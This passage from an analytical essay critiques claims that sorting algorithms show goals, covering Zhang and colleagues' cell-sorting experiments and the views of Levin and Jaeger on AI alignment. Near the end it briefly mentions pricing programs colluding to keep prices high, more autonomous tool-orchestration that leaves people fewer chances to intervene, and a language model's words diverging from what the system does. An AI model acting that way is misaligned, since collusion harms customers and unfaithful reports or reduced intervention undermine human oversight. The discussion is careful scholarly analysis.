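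The cells, which were numbers, sorted themselves. With frozen cells in the way, they ended with fewer errors than the centrally controlled versions. This result about reliability is useful whether or not the numbers have goals.

Zhang and colleagues also report delayed gratification, in which the list becomes less sorted for a while on the way to a better result. Watson has proposed this as a sign of goals, so it is worth seeing how a simple rule can produce it. They measured progress by how many cells were larger than the cell on their left. Here is what bubble sort does to a list of four numbers:

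| List | Neighbouring pairs in the right order | Pairs in the wrong order, at any distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

Every swap improves the list by the measure in the last column. Under the bubble and insertion rules, cells swap only with a neighbour and only if the two are in the wrong order, so each swap removes exactly one wrongly ordered pair, even when some cells are frozen. The list gets worse before it gets better in the middle column, but this apparent detour comes from how Zhang and colleagues measured progress.

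Zhang and colleagues argue reasonably that the detours weren't random. The average score for delayed gratification rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three in bubble sort, and from 1.1 to 1.19 in insertion sort. Selection sort showed no clear trend. But a frozen cell changes which swaps are possible, which could change how often sortedness dips without any cell adopting a new strategy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules contain no step for noticing a frozen cell or checking whether a move worked.

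The most surprising result was that when a list mixed cells with different rules, cells of the same type tended to cluster during sorting, although no cell could detect another's type. When bubble and selection cells shared a list, the proportion of neighbours of the same type rose from about 50% to a peak of 72%. In a control where the two types differed only in label and followed the same rule, the peak was 65%. For selection and insertion cells, the peak was 69%, compared with 57% in the control.

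Zhang and colleagues suspected that faster cells were reaching their places first. To check, they used lists with ten copies of each number, so that clusters could last without disrupting the sorted order. Clusters lasted to the end when selection cells shared a list with either of the other types. When bubble and insertion cells shared a list, the clustering peaked early. Selection sort took about 1,100 swaps to finish, whereas the other two took about 2,450 and 2,480. Zhang and colleagues accept that this difference in speed could explain the clustering. Cells that move at similar speeds can end up together without any preference for their own type.

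They nevertheless describe the clustering as aiming for a specific value, such as 69%. An average doesn't show an aim, since a fair coin lands heads about half the time without aiming to. If the cells had a preferred amount of clustering, they should restore it after someone scatters the clusters, and lists that start with more than 69% should fall to that level. Without such a result, it doesn't follow that the cells have "intrinsic motivation".

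Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more relevant to groups of AI agents. They told one type of cell to sort upward and the other downward, and the lists settled between 38% and 74% sorted, depending on the pair of rules. Reading either type's instructions alone would not have revealed this outcome. Engineers should test mixed groups of agents as groups because rules interact, not because the group has a hidden goal.

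### Minds from a space of patterns

In his alignment essay, Levin draws the much stronger conclusion that we help minds enter the physical world from a "latent space" of patterns more than we make them. He calls this ingression and admits that the existence of the space is highly controversial. He thinks a system's real mind lies in what it does despite its design, rather than in what its algorithm or chance makes it do.

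The idea that designers don't put everything into a system has some merit. A program that lists prime numbers prints nothing between 113 and 127, although no line of code tells it to skip those numbers. The gap comes from mathematics, not from the programmer's wishes, but it isn't a motivation, and we can explain it without supposing that anything entered the computer.

The sorting study also fits badly with Levin's description of a mind. Zhang and colleagues call their algorithms deterministic, so the clustering follows from the rules and the starting order, even though the designers didn't foresee it. To support ingression, Levin would need to predict something about a new system's goals that we couldn't already work out from its rules and surroundings.

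Much of his advice doesn't depend on cells having goals. He argues that people disagree too deeply for anyone to align AI with "human values", so those who build it must say openly whose preferences they have chosen. That would be equally true if minds came entirely from brains. He also warns that a language model's words may be a poor guide to what the whole system is doing. This warning assumes only that what a system prints can differ from what else happens inside it.

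Levin's comparison of AI systems with children requires a further assumption. He thinks we must balance control with room for a system's innate tendencies to develop, but a tendency deserves room for its own sake only if the system has interests that we could frustrate. Levin gives no reason to think that clustering is in the interest of a list of numbers. His idea that new goals come from an unexplored space depends directly on ingression, and he concedes that nobody knows whether such goals will tend to be good. He finds it encouraging that the first major new ability his group found in Anthrobots, small moving clusters of human cells, was healing, but he doesn't treat this as a guarantee.

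### If algorithms have no goals of their own

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that cells have goals of their own, even without cognition, because they make themselves. By contrast, he argues that an algorithm's goals always come from the people who supply its instructions, data and objectives. He also holds that nothing is at stake for an algorithm, because anyone can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how it works. He would drop the term "AI agent".

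Most of the practical lessons would still hold if Jaeger is right. Programs can share information, and people can build feedback into them. Faulty programs can spread if a manager keeps copying them. A group of programs could also keep prices high, though Jaeger would say that the group has no goal of its own. The lesson about care would not hold, because an algorithm can't be concerned about anyone. Nor would Levin's advice to let a system's own tendencies develop, although we should still expect software to surprise us.

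Jaeger concludes that an unaligned general intelligence operating freely is extremely unlikely, and that people should worry instead about how narrower AI affects human behaviour. But a system can do great harm with a borrowed goal. A homing torpedo that locks on to the wrong ship will still sink it. Pezzulo and Levin report that engineers are making the software that organises a model's tools and tasks more autonomous. This leaves people fewer chances to step in when the model pursues a borrowed goal badly, even if, as Jaeger could fairly argue, it doesn't give the model a goal of its own.

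He also says that an algorithm always acts on behalf of a person or organisation, a useful reminder to ask who is responsible for it. This is harder to answer for a group of algorithms. If the two shops in the pricing example bought their programs from different companies, each program would act for its own shop, but nobody would have asked for what the programs did together.
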